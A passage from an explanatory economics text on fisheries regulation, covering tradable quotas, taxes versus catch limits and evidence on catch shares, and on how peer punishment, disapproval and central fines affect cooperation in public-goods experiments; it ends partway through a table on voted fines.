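Economists call these shares individual transferable quotas (ITQs). They are one type of catch share, a term that also covers quotas for groups. Each holder usually has a percentage of the limit rather than a fixed tonnage, which gives holders a reason to accept a low limit while a stock recovers. If the limit later rises from 64 to 96 tonnes, a 5% share grows from 3.2 to 4.8 tonnes.

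ITQs fall well short of full private ownership, because they give holders the right to land fish, but the fish in the water still belong to nobody. A single owner of the whole stock would choose 16 boats without any rule, and such ownership can work for a lake. With ITQs, someone has to set the limit and check landings, because a holder who secretly lands too much gains at the expense of the rest. Fish also cross borders. *Fisheries regulatory regimes and resilience to climate change* gives the example of Pacific salmon, over which the United States and Canada came into conflict after an unexpected environmental change.

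### Choosing a tax or a limit under uncertainty

The landing tax and the tradable limit lead to the same fleet only because the regulator knows every number in the model. Real regulators have to estimate those numbers. For instance, *Multispecies fisheries management of the Sultanate of Oman using bioeconomic model* applied similar benchmarks to four species using 31 years of catch records and a survey of fishermen about prices and costs.

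In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a tax or a limit is safer when the regulator must act before learning people's costs. A tax fixes the price but leaves the size of the catch uncertain, whereas under a limit the uncertainty is in the cost. The tax is better if, as the catch grows, the cost of one more tonne rises more steeply than its value falls. Otherwise the limit is better.

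In a hypothetical small herring fishery, catching another tonne costs 4 at first, and this cost rises by 2 with each tonne landed. The value of another tonne to society, after subtracting the harm to the stock, starts at 16 and falls by 1 with each tonne. Cost and value both equal 12 at 4 tonnes. The regulator can cap the catch at 4 tonnes or set a tax that leaves fishers 12 per tonne. Then fuel prices change, and every tonne costs 3 more or 3 less than expected, with equal probability. The second row of the table shows the same case with a value that starts at 28 and falls by 4 with each tonne.

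| Fall in value per tonne | Best catch (high / low cost) | Catch with tax | Catch with limit | Average loss with tax | Average loss with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 5 | 2.5 / 5.5 | 4 / 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 5.5 | 4 / 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is σ²(c − b)/(2c²), where σ² is the variance of the error in costs (9 in the example), c is how steeply the cost of the next tonne rises, and b is how steeply its value falls. The formula gives 1.125 for the first row and −2.25 for the second, which are the differences between the losses in the table. Errors about the value of fish do not affect the choice, because they cause the same loss under either tool.

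Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, showed that the rule carries over to fish that swim in dense schools, such as herring, because the cost of catching them depends little on the size of the stock. The rule may fail for cod, which spread out and become more expensive to find as they grow scarce. They cite a count of about 55 fisheries under individual quotas and none under taxes, which they find surprising. The reason is probably political, since a tax takes the profit from the people whose cooperation the government needs.

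The size of the stock may be even harder to know than the cost of fishing. Weitzman (2002), in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, considered a regulator who has to act before knowing how many young fish will join the stock, and found that a fee on landings does better than a quota. In the Gordon-Schaefer example, the tax of 6.67 makes fishing unprofitable below 600 tonnes, so boats stop if a bad year takes the stock below that level. A fixed limit of 96 tonnes stays the same when the stock falls. The stock grows by 96 tonnes a year at both 600 and 400 tonnes, but below 400 it grows by less than the boats take. If the regulator believes there are 600 tonnes when there are only 390, and never revises the limit, the fleet will wipe out the stock even if every boat obeys the limit and boats can trade their shares of it.

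But a tax has other weaknesses. If the price of fish doubles to 20, the same tax of 6.67 lets boats drive the stock down to 150 tonnes, while the limit still holds the catch at 96. Hannesson and Kennedy (2005), in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, simulated several kinds of uncertainty. Imprecise stock estimates favoured fees, but uncertainty about fish prices, or about how available the fish are to the boats, could favour quotas.

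### Do tradable quotas prevent collapse?

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compiled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted individual transferable quotas (ITQs). They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries met that definition, and the rate among ITQ fisheries was about half that of the others.

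Governments did not choose ITQ fisheries at random, so these may already have been healthier. Costello and colleagues therefore matched them with other fisheries of the same ecosystem, genus or species. In these comparisons, ITQ fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in collapse, and each additional year under ITQs lowered the risk by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. This yearly reduction roughly cancelled the yearly rise in collapses elsewhere. They also calculated that only 9% of fisheries would have been in collapse by 2003 if all had switched to ITQs in 1970. This figure is less reliable because many of the ITQ fisheries were in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which can enforce catch limits better than most places.

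A decade later, Isaksen and Richter (2018) repeated the exercise with about 170 national fishing zones and 800 species in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*. They found that the fisheries that adopted quotas had been doing better than the others even before adoption, which makes a simple comparison unreliable. Controlling for factors such as national income and the health of other stocks in the same zone reduced the estimated benefit from 10 to 7 percentage points. They also used a country's tradable quotas in areas such as forests, water and pollution to predict whether it would adopt them for fish, and again found fewer collapses under quotas.

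Isaksen and Richter found little benefit in the first decade, then a reduction of 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26, though the last figure is based only on the earliest adopters. The effect was larger where holders could trade their quotas, where the law protected ownership strongly and where the fish reproduced quickly.

Both studies judged the state of a stock mainly by its catch, which can also fall because a government lowers the limit or buyers lose interest. Studies that use estimates of the fish in the water are less encouraging. Isaksen and Richter reviewed several that found little or no average effect, and their own analysis of a small sample of such estimates found no statistically significant effect. One study they discuss found that ITQs helped overfished stocks but made no difference to healthy ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

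It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the shares and how much from the limit. *Regulating Biological Resources*, a working paper, evaluates an American law that requires regulators to rebuild overfished stocks, using similar European fisheries for comparison. Fish populations under the policy rose by 52% relative to the comparison, and catch and revenue returned to their earlier levels or higher. The law does not require dividing the catch into shares. Strict limits can evidently restore a stock, as they do in the model, so the stronger case for ITQs is that they stop people from wasting money to land the same catch.

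### Longer seasons and higher profits

The evidence for that economic benefit is better. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, compared 39 American catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries that had not made the change. On average, catch shares added about a month to the time fleets took to land 80% of their yearly catch (Birkenbach, *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*). The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries, which tended to involve cheaper species that crews may have caught quickly to leave time for more valuable ones.

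The reef fisheries on the two sides of Florida can be compared more closely. Boats on both coasts are about 35 feet long, use similar gear and sell to the same markets. Most of the revenue on the Gulf of Mexico side comes from species under ITQs, while the Atlantic side has trip limits and closures. In 2020, Atlantic boats fishing for golden tilefish with hook and line could land at most 500 pounds per trip, and their season still ended on 23 July. Longline boats there stopped on 18 February and got nine more days in March. Gulf boats could fish for the same species all year.

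Liese and Crosson (2023), in *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes*, used logbooks and cost surveys to estimate what the Gulf and Atlantic fisheries earned beyond all their costs, including the owners' time and capital. The Gulf fishery earned more, by about 30% of revenue. The Atlantic fishery had lost almost all of its potential surplus, mostly through lower fish prices and wasted fuel. The Gulf also has a larger and shallower continental shelf, so the difference in rules may not account for the whole gap.

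Individual quotas bring some of their benefits even without free trade. In *Economic gains from individual fishing quotas*, Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) found higher productivity, and higher prices for some of the main species, in Norwegian coastal fisheries that tightly restrict quota transfers. A guaranteed share is enough to end the race to fish, and trade then determines how many boats remain.

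### Who receives the shares

Governments have usually given the first shares to boat owners according to their past catch, as Iceland did for cod in 1984. In the example, the shares yield 640 a year, and at an interest rate of 5% the right to that income forever is worth 12,800. The first holders get this right free, while anyone who enters later pays the full price for it and makes only a normal living.

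*Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) examines four American quota programmes and includes interviews with fishermen. One Gulf fisherman estimated that a newcomer would need $2 million of quota to earn $150,000 a year. In the Mid-Atlantic clam fishery, the formula for allocating quota used each boat's catch from 1979 to 1988, dropping its two worst years and counting its best four twice. Hired captains had caught many of the clams but received no quota because they did not own the boats.

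A government could auction the shares instead of giving them away, which American law allows if the auction is fair. But an auction, like a landing tax, is politically difficult because the owners would have to pay for what they used to get free. Giving shares away wins their consent at the public's expense. American law partly limits what the public gives up by treating shares as a privilege that the government can change or revoke without compensation. That makes mistakes easier to correct, but less secure shares also give holders less reason to care about the future of the stock.

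### Fewer owners and fewer jobs

ITQs work partly by reducing the number of boats. In the example, the profit comes from landing the same catch with 16 boats instead of 48. *Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries* (Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold, 2024) examines the cod fishery after a 2004 reform allowed quota transfers, and indicates that trading led boats to leave. Whether this is a gain depends on what the crews do next. The model counts their wages as a cost because it assumes they could earn as much elsewhere. In a remote port with no other employer, that assumption is false and the gain is smaller than 640.

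The clam fishery had around 600 crew positions when its ITQs began and about 250 seven years later. In the groundfish fishery off New England, the number of active boats fell by 37% in the first five years of catch shares, according to Spiegel and colleagues, though it had already been falling. Owners there often deduct the cost of leased quota before they pay the crew. Crew who stayed in Alaska's crab fishery seem to have fared better. Hakai Magazine's *Choosing Winners and Losers in Alaska's Crab Fishery* reported that there were fewer jobs after quotas began in 2005, but that they lasted longer and paid comparable wages.

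In *Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries*, Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues (2025) reviewed research published since 2010 and found that few economists had measured who gains or loses income when a fishery changes its rules.

Regulators commonly respond to concentration by capping the share any one owner can hold. These caps are often set too high or adopted too late. The clam fishery had no cap for more than 30 years, and the one it adopted in 2022 allows a single owner 35% of the surfclam quota, more than anyone held at the time. In the Gulf, the largest producers landed more than the cap by leasing quota from others. But in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a strict cap of 2.7% in a Pacific groundfish fishery, accepting that regulators may protect small boats as well as competition.

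Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme bars most leasing and generally requires the quota holder to be on board. Some holders comply by riding along while others fish.

### Fish that never reach the dock

Quotas count only the fish that boats land, so crews have an incentive to throw less valuable fish back, often dead. This is called high-grading. If quota costs 6.67 per tonne and small fish sell for 5, a crew does better by dumping the small fish it has already caught than by landing them. Jensen and Vestergaard (2002) discuss a study that found ITQs can cause high-grading even when it is wasteful for society. A landing tax of 6.67 creates the same incentive, so switching from quotas to a tax would not remove the need to monitor what crews do on deck.

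Discarding can fall under catch shares. Spiegel and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of catch shares, cite a study in which discards of non-target species fell by an average of 31% within five years. Crews with a guaranteed share can leave a spot full of the wrong fish without losing their share to other boats.

### Giving shares to communities

Shares can also go to communities. In 1992, the US Congress set aside part of the Bering Sea catch, generally about 10%, for 65 small, mostly Indigenous villages in western Alaska. Six non-profit organisations manage these quotas for the villages and cannot sell them. They may lease the yearly catch to industrial fleets or invest in those fleets, and must spend the proceeds on activities related to fishing and the coast.

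Berman (2024), in *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries*, used census records from 1990 to 2016 to compare Indigenous residents of these villages with those of nearby villages that did not qualify. Relative to the comparison group, individual earnings rose by 47%, household income rose by 16%, and the odds of living in poverty fell by 18%. Education did not improve. The earnings estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values from 6% to 104%. Berman had only one year of data from before the programme, so he could not check whether the two groups of villages were already following different trends.

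The villagers mostly do not catch these fish themselves. The programme leaves the industrial fleet in place and redirects part of its profit, much as a government could with a landing tax.

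## Groups whose members can punish each other

Tolls and quotas need an authority that can collect money or inspect a catch. A group without one can still let its members punish each other, which economists call peer punishment. Researchers study it by adding a second stage to each round of the public-goods game, in which players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce another player's earnings.

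Suppose each token spent on punishment removes three tokens from its target. Three players give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing, so the givers earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. The free-rider would have earned 32 by giving everything, so a punishment must remove more than 12 tokens to make free-riding unprofitable. If each giver spends 2 tokens, the free-rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, while each giver is left with 22. The punishment lowers the group's total from 116 to 92. If the free-rider then gives everything from the next round on, the total rises to 128 per round, and the group makes up its loss in two rounds.

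### Why selfish players should never punish

Each giver earns 8 tokens more per round once the free-rider cooperates, so punishing looks worthwhile when many rounds remain. This fails if everyone is selfish, knows that the others are too, and knows which round is the last. In the last round a punisher has nothing to gain, so nobody punishes, and nobody gives because there is no punishment to fear. Punishing in the round before cannot change what happens in the last one, so nobody does it then either. The same reasoning applies back to the first round. Among strangers, selfish people would not punish even without a known last round, because any benefit of reforming a free-rider goes to the people that free-rider meets next.

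Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich, using the game from the running example. Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Some groups stayed together, while others were reshuffled after each round. A player could assign up to ten punishment points to each other group member. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The computer hid who had punished whom and shuffled the order of the players on the screen, so nobody could build a reputation.

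| Average tokens given (out of 20) | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same students gave nothing when it was not. Students received more punishment points the further their gift fell below the average of the others. In fixed groups, 89% of those punished for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round.

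Fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds. After that they earned more, and by the last round the difference was about 20%. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

### Why many people punish anyway

In a 2002 follow-up, Fehr and Gächter made sure that punishers could not benefit later, because none of the 240 students met the same person twice. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Still, 84% of the students punished someone at least once in six rounds, and gifts again rose when punishment was possible. The economists attributed the punishment to anger. Fehr and Gächter (1999), an early draft of the Zurich paper, compares it to fistfights in petrol queues during the 1979 oil crisis, when drivers fought people who pushed in, although they were unlikely to see them again.

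Anger seems to guide punishment less precisely outside the laboratory. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* describes a field experiment in which people did not punish a large violation more than a small one. Survey respondents rated the large violation only about 12% more annoying.

Punishers may also care more about relative earnings than about changing anyone's behaviour. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six short games in which another player might steal 20p. They could then pay 10p to cut that player's money, usually by 30p. In one game the thief ended up with 70p and the victim with 50p, so punishing left both with 40p. In another, the thief was still poorer than the victim after stealing. Someone who wants to deter theft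 would punish in both games, but someone who wants equality would punish only in the first.

About 13% of participants punished only where it reduced inequality, and about 2% punished in a pattern that fit deterring theft or enforcing a rule against it. The largest group, 42% in Britain and 45% in the United States, never punished. Most of them said they would have done so if it had been free. Because each game was played only once, nobody could see a thief reform, so the results may understate how often people punish to change behaviour.

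These figures are hard to reconcile with the 84% in the 2002 experiment. The students there had more chances to punish, and they faced people who were benefiting from the students' own gifts, which may explain part of the difference. It would still be risky for a designer to assume that nearly everyone will help enforce the rules.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

Some students in Zurich punished people who had given more than the average. Students said in a questionnaire that some punishers had made mistakes, some wanted to earn more than the others, and some were free-riders who expected high givers to punish them and took revenge in advance.

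In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the four-person game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston and Nottingham to Muscat and Chengdu. Groups stayed the same and played ten rounds with the three-for-one punishment and ten without it. The researchers defined antisocial punishment as punishing someone who had given at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and common in Muscat and Athens. With punishment available, the average gift ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

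Antisocial punishment was more common in places where the rule of law was weak and surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. With one student sample per city, the comparison cannot establish that these conditions caused the antisocial punishment, but it does show that the same rules can produce near-complete cooperation in one place and little in another.

The Zurich design also protected punishers from retaliation, because the people they punished could not identify them. The economist Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Contributions then declined about as fast as in games without punishment, in both fixed and reshuffled groups. Retaliation is also possible in a workplace or a village, where people usually know who reported them.

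Punishment enforces whatever the group expects, even when that does harm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the game in which giving reduced the group's total, as it does in the running example when the return is below 0.25. The group therefore did best when nobody gave. The average gift still rose from 0.7 to 3.4 units per round when players could punish each other, and most of the punishment fell on people who gave little.

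### Letting people choose their group

If punishment is unpleasant and expensive, people may prefer to avoid groups that use it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 students, divided into populations of 12, over 30 rounds. Each round, every player chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to reward another member with one token or to punish them by removing three. The other group had no sanctions. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 in both groups.

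Only about a third of the players chose the group with sanctions at first. They gave more from the beginning, while contributions in the other group fell. By the end, more than 90% of the players were in the group with sanctions and were giving nearly everything.

In the experiment, people chose to join a scheme that could punish them once they had seen how it worked, just as experience changed minds about Stockholm's congestion charge. But the scheme also included rewards, and people were free to leave. Cooperators could abandon a failing group, which villagers or users of a shared fishing ground often cannot do.

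### Changing 14 features at once

By the mid-2020s, researchers had published more than 2,500 papers on punishment and cooperation, with conflicting results about whether punishment leaves groups better off. Most experiments varied only one or two features. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) varied 14 at once across 360 experimental conditions, with 7,100 online participants making 147,618 decisions. A preprint of the same study, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

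Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. The return on each coin given ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. The games also varied in whether players could chat, reward each other or see each other's earnings, and in how much a punishment cost the punisher and took from the target. The researchers ran the games in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. They looked for patterns in 320 conditions spread evenly over the possible combinations, each played about once, and then checked those patterns on 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 groups in each.

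To compare such different games, they needed a measure of welfare that did not depend on the size of the stakes. Their normalised efficiency is

(group's earnings − earnings if nobody gives) / (earnings if everybody gives − earnings if nobody gives).

In the running example these benchmarks are 80 and 128 tokens. A group that earns 104 has captured half of the possible gain from cooperation, so its efficiency is 0.5. The group with one free-rider has an efficiency of 0.75 if nobody punishes, and 0.25 in the round in which the givers spend 6 tokens to remove 18. Efficiency falls below zero if a group gives nothing and its members punish each other, and it can exceed 1 if players reward each other generously.

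In the first wave, punishment raised the average contribution from 73% to 80% of what players had, but average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Without punishments or rewards, efficiency equals the share contributed, so contributions of 80% would have given an efficiency of about 0.80. Punishment therefore reduced efficiency by roughly 0.17, more than twice the 0.07 gained from the extra contributions. In the new conditions, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop barely within the range that chance could explain.

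The measured effect of punishment varied widely between games. In the first wave, efficiency fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst cluster of similar conditions, a loss of 44%, and rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best, a gain of 43%. In the second wave, the worst result was again a loss of 44%, but the best was a gain of 29%. The 29% gain is the better guide to how much punishment can help, because it comes from repeated trials of the same game. Even these extremes are partly due to chance, since the researchers estimate that real differences between games account for a little over a third of the variation in measured effects, and sampling error for the rest.

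### Which features matter

To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict efficiency under punishment in the second. They then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became, since shuffling an important feature should make them much worse.

| Feature | Rise in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
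|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Positive |
| Money starts in the pot, and players withdraw it | 18% | Positive if they can withdraw part of it, negative if they must choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Positive |
| Damage done per coin spent on punishing | About 0 | None detected |

Communication was more than three times as important as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on how much each member should give and who will punish, which makes punishment less arbitrary and keeps several people from punishing the same free-rider. Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it does suggest that a structural change as simple as adding a chat window can determine whether an incentive helps or harms.

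Starting with the money in the pot, the second feature in the table, doesn't change the payoffs. Keeping 5 of 20 coins has the same result whether a player declines to put them in or takes them out. Both this feature and a longer game helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Seeing a free-rider earn more may discourage people from giving or punishing.

The finding on game length partly conflicts with earlier work. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment raised earnings in the long ones, even though players could not talk. Fixed groups in Zurich also gained from punishment without talking. Those groups were small and made up of students, so the model's rule about game length may not hold in every setting.

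It is more surprising that the damage done per token spent hardly mattered. In the running example, the givers would have to spend 13 tokens to deter a free-rider if each token removed one, but only 5 if each removed three. The setting may matter more than the strength of the punishment. The researchers also raise the possibility that the model fit quirks of the first wave and missed a real effect.

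### Predicting whether punishment will help

The model predicts a group's efficiency with punishment from its efficiency without punishment and the features of the game. A designer who can see how a group is doing would have the same information when deciding whether to let its members punish each other. The best version, a regression that included every pair of features and gave less weight to those that added little, explained 53% of the variation across the 20 new games. A plain regression without the pairs explained 38%. The difference is consistent with features working in combination.

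The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. Each group's average forecast was barely better than always guessing the mean, and none of the 553 people beat the model. Knowing the literature did not seem to help. But the model's lead over the academics' average forecast is uncertain because there were only 20 games to predict, and the 95% interval for the gap just includes zero.

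The model provides little evidence about how punishment would work in an office or a city. All the participants came from two online recruitment platforms, and the comparison of 16 cities suggests that results depend on who is playing. Abdullah Almaatouq, who led the work with Mohammed Alsobay, warned of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). He advised policymakers to run the same kind of experiment in their own setting.

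### Who pays for the punishing?

Punishment is itself a public good. When one giver punishes a free-rider, the other givers benefit without paying. In the running example, spending 5 tokens on punishment is enough to make free-riding unprofitable, and each giver gains 8 in the next round if the free-rider reforms. One giver would therefore profit even from paying the whole 5, but each would rather somebody else did. This problem is called second-order free-riding, and among the three givers it is a game of chicken. In the last round, or among strangers, nobody has a selfish reason to pay. Punishing people who fail to punish raises the same problem, since someone has to pay for that too.

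One proposal is that punishers may recover the cost of punishing through their reputation, because punishing shows that they care about the group and so wins them trust. But Claessens and colleagues point out that people may also think badly of someone who harms others, even for a good reason. Alsobay and colleagues varied whether players could see who had punished or rewarded them, and this was not among the features that mattered most.

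Group members can also coordinate their punishment. In 2010 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed a model in which people signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others signal too. A lone giver who spends 2 tokens on punishment leaves the free-rider with 38, still more than the 32 from cooperating, so those tokens are wasted. The three givers can avoid that risk by pledging to punish only if all of them join.

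*Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* describes an experiment with 252 participants in which punishment required agreement among group members. This kind of punishment did not raise cooperation when players sometimes received wrong information about who had contributed.

### Disapproval against punishment

The cheapest solution is to let members express disapproval. This costs neither side any money, so nobody has a financial reason to leave it to others. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, repeated the Zurich experiment and added a version in which the points members assigned to each other had no effect on earnings. Several experiments of this kind found that disapproval alone raises cooperation, sometimes about as much as costly punishment does.

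Most of those experiments were short. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) had 56 fixed groups of four Canadian students play the game for 40 rounds, without telling them how long it would last. Some groups could pay to punish, some could send disapproval points, and some could do neither. In a fourth condition, players rated their disapproval, but nobody else saw the ratings.

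Gifts rose at first in both the groups with punishment and the groups with disapproval, and the difference between the two in the first seven rounds was small enough to be chance. In the last seven rounds the difference was about six times as large. Gifts had kept rising in the groups with punishment, but in the groups with disapproval they had fallen to the level of groups that could do neither. Players in the disapproval groups sent more points as the game went on, but the points had less and less effect, apparently because players had learned that they had no consequences.

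Although groups that could punish gave more over the forty rounds, they earned less than the others in the early rounds. In the last seven rounds they earned slightly more than the groups with disapproval or with neither option, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups that could punish could not talk, so the result fits the pattern that Alsobay and colleagues found in long games.

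Groups whose disapproval ratings stayed private gave the most in the early rounds, although the ratings could not have influenced anyone. Only the first seven of the 14 groups in that condition gave so much, and Sparks and colleagues suspect a fluke. If they are right, chance can considerably shift the average of a dozen or so groups. The experiment's other comparisons rest on similar numbers of groups, so they also call for caution.

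Sparks and colleagues regard disapproval as a warning that works as long as punishment may follow. They cite laboratory experiments in which groups that could both express disapproval and punish cooperated more, or earned more, than groups that could do only one. Similarly, communities that manage shared resources successfully often start with mild penalties and raise them for repeat offenders. When a free-rider responds to the warning, the punisher doesn't have to spend resources on punishing, and the group doesn't lose what the punishment would have destroyed.

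## A central authority that fines or rewards

When players punish each other, each would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, and the person they punish may retaliate. Many groups avoid both problems by giving the job to a central authority, such as a tax office, a building manager or the chair of a committee. The authority can fine people who hold back or reward people who contribute. It has to decide how large the fines or rewards should be and how often to check on people, and someone has to pay for the checking.

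### How large a fine must be

In the running example, a player gains 0.6 by withholding a token, so a fine of more than 0.6 for each token withheld makes giving everything a dominant strategy. If the authority charges one fixed fine for any shortfall, the fine must exceed 12, because a player who will be fined anyway does best to withhold all 20 tokens.

These figures assume that the authority catches every free-rider. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. If the authority catches a free-rider with probability p, the fine must exceed 12/p tokens, which is 48 tokens when the chance is one in four.

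Inspections cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. An authority can therefore save money by inspecting less and fining more, but only up to the amount a free-rider can pay. A free-rider among three givers earns only 44 tokens and cannot pay a fine of 48. Free-riding gains 12 tokens, so even a fine that takes all 44 deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 12/44, or about 27%. The required chance is higher if fewer of the others give, because the free-rider then has less to lose.

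| Other players who give 20 | Free-rider's earnings | Lowest inspection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 27% |
| 2 | 36 | 33% |
| 1 | 28 | 43% |
| 0 | 20 | 60% |

When the authority inspects between 27% and 60% of players, they face an assurance game. Suppose it inspects 30% and takes everything from those who gave nothing. If the other three players give, a player earns 32 by giving and 30.8 on average by free-riding. If the others free-ride, giving earns 8 and free-riding averages 14. Inspecting 30% is therefore enough to sustain cooperation but not to start it. The authority could inspect 60% of players at first and cut the rate to a little over 27% once everyone gives.

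Fining honest givers by mistake weakens deterrence because it shrinks the added risk of a fine that comes with free-riding. If the authority fines a quarter of free-riders but also a tenth of honest givers, free-riding raises the risk by only 15 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 80 to outweigh a gain of 12 from not contributing.

The cost of inspections also limits enforcement. If each inspection costs 12 tokens, checking all four players every round uses up the group's whole gain from cooperation. At an inspection rate of 27%, the authority makes only 1.1 inspections a round on average, so cooperation is worth enforcing as long as each inspection costs less than 44 tokens.

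### Paying people who cooperate

A reward of more than 0.6 for each token given has the same effect on a player's decision as the fine. Rewards cost more as players give more, up to the full 48 tokens that the group gains from cooperating, while a fine that works raises almost nothing to pay the inspectors.

The 48 tokens are not necessarily lost, because the players receive them. Suppose the authority taxes each player 12 tokens and pays 12 back to anyone who gave everything. If all four do so, each still ends up with 32. But a free-rider pays the tax and gets nothing back, so the reward has the same effect as a fine of 12. Rewards differ from fines only when the money comes from outside the group. People will then join the scheme voluntarily, whereas nobody has a selfish reason to volunteer for a fine unless it also changes what others do.

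Rewards are also not limited by how much the players have. An authority that checks one player in four can promise 48 tokens to each giver it checks, even though no player has 48 tokens to lose. This again costs 48 tokens a round on average.

### Fining only the lowest contributor

An authority with few inspectors may not need to pursue every low contributor. Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, proposed fining only the person who contributes least. The fine is just large enough that this person would have been better off as the second-lowest contributor.

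In the running example, the lowest giver would pay a fine equal to the difference between the two lowest gifts, plus 1 token. Players who tie for lowest all pay it. If all four give the same amount below 20, each pays 1 token. If everyone gives 20, nobody pays.

Suppose three players give 10 tokens and the fourth gives 4. Before the fine, the fourth player has 29.6 and the others have 23.6. The fine of 7 leaves the fourth player with 22.6. By giving 11 instead, that player would have earned 25.4 and paid no fine. The other three would then have been the lowest contributors and paid 2 tokens each, so they also have a reason to give more.

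Even if all four settle on 11, any of them would gain by giving 12, because the extra token costs only 0.6 and avoids the fine of 1. The same is true at every level below 20. At 20, a player who drops to 19 gains 0.6 but pays a fine of 2. Full contribution by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium.

Andreoni and Gee compare the scheme to police who stop only the fastest car on a motorway, so that every driver wants to be at most the second fastest. The authority needs to know only who the two lowest contributors are and how much they gave. But the scheme relies on people expecting others to respond to it. A player who believes the rest will stay at 10 has a reason to give 11, but not 20.

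Andreoni and Gee tested the idea on 192 students in groups of four, which they reshuffled every round. Each student had 5 tokens. A token was worth $3 to a student who kept it, or $2 to each of the four group members if given. Each student would earn $16 a round if nobody gave and $41 if everyone gave all their tokens. The students played ten rounds under one set of rules and ten more under another. The table shows the groups that began without enforcement.

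| Rules | Tokens given (out of 5) | Earnings per round | Cost of punishment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement (rounds 1–10) | 1.56 | $23.82 | – |
| Fine on the lowest contributor, imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 | $1.06 |
| Same fine, if the group pays for it | 4.16 | $35.44 | $1.35 |
| Players punish each other | 4.11 | $30.69 | $5.86 |

Groups that had to pay for the scheme needed to raise $2 before each round. No student could put in more than $1, so at least two had to contribute, and everyone got their money back if the total fell short. This fund was itself a public good, and each student could have left the paying to others. But groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time, and 90% of groups paid more than necessary. An average contribution of 50 cents brought each member a predicted gain of about $25. When a group failed to raise the money, its members earned $19.55.

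Peer punishment produced almost as much giving as the hired enforcer, but destroyed far more money. In another treatment, students who had already played ten rounds with peer punishment could keep punishing each other and also hire the enforcer. They earned about $9 a round more than students who had only peer punishment, mainly because they largely stopped punishing each other once they hired the enforcer. But the enforcer was a computer that made no mistakes, took no bribes and cost little, so the experiment shows what delegation can achieve under nearly ideal conditions.

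### Letting the group vote on fines

A fine too small to deter a selfish person may still work if the group has chosen it. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, put 102 Swiss students in groups of three for a single round. Each had 20 points and got back half a point for each point given, so giving nothing earned a student 10 points more than giving all 20. Anyone who gave less than 20 paid a fixed fine of either 4 points, which was too low to deter, or 14. The experimenters imposed the fine on some groups and let others vote on it first.

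| Share of points given | Imposed | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
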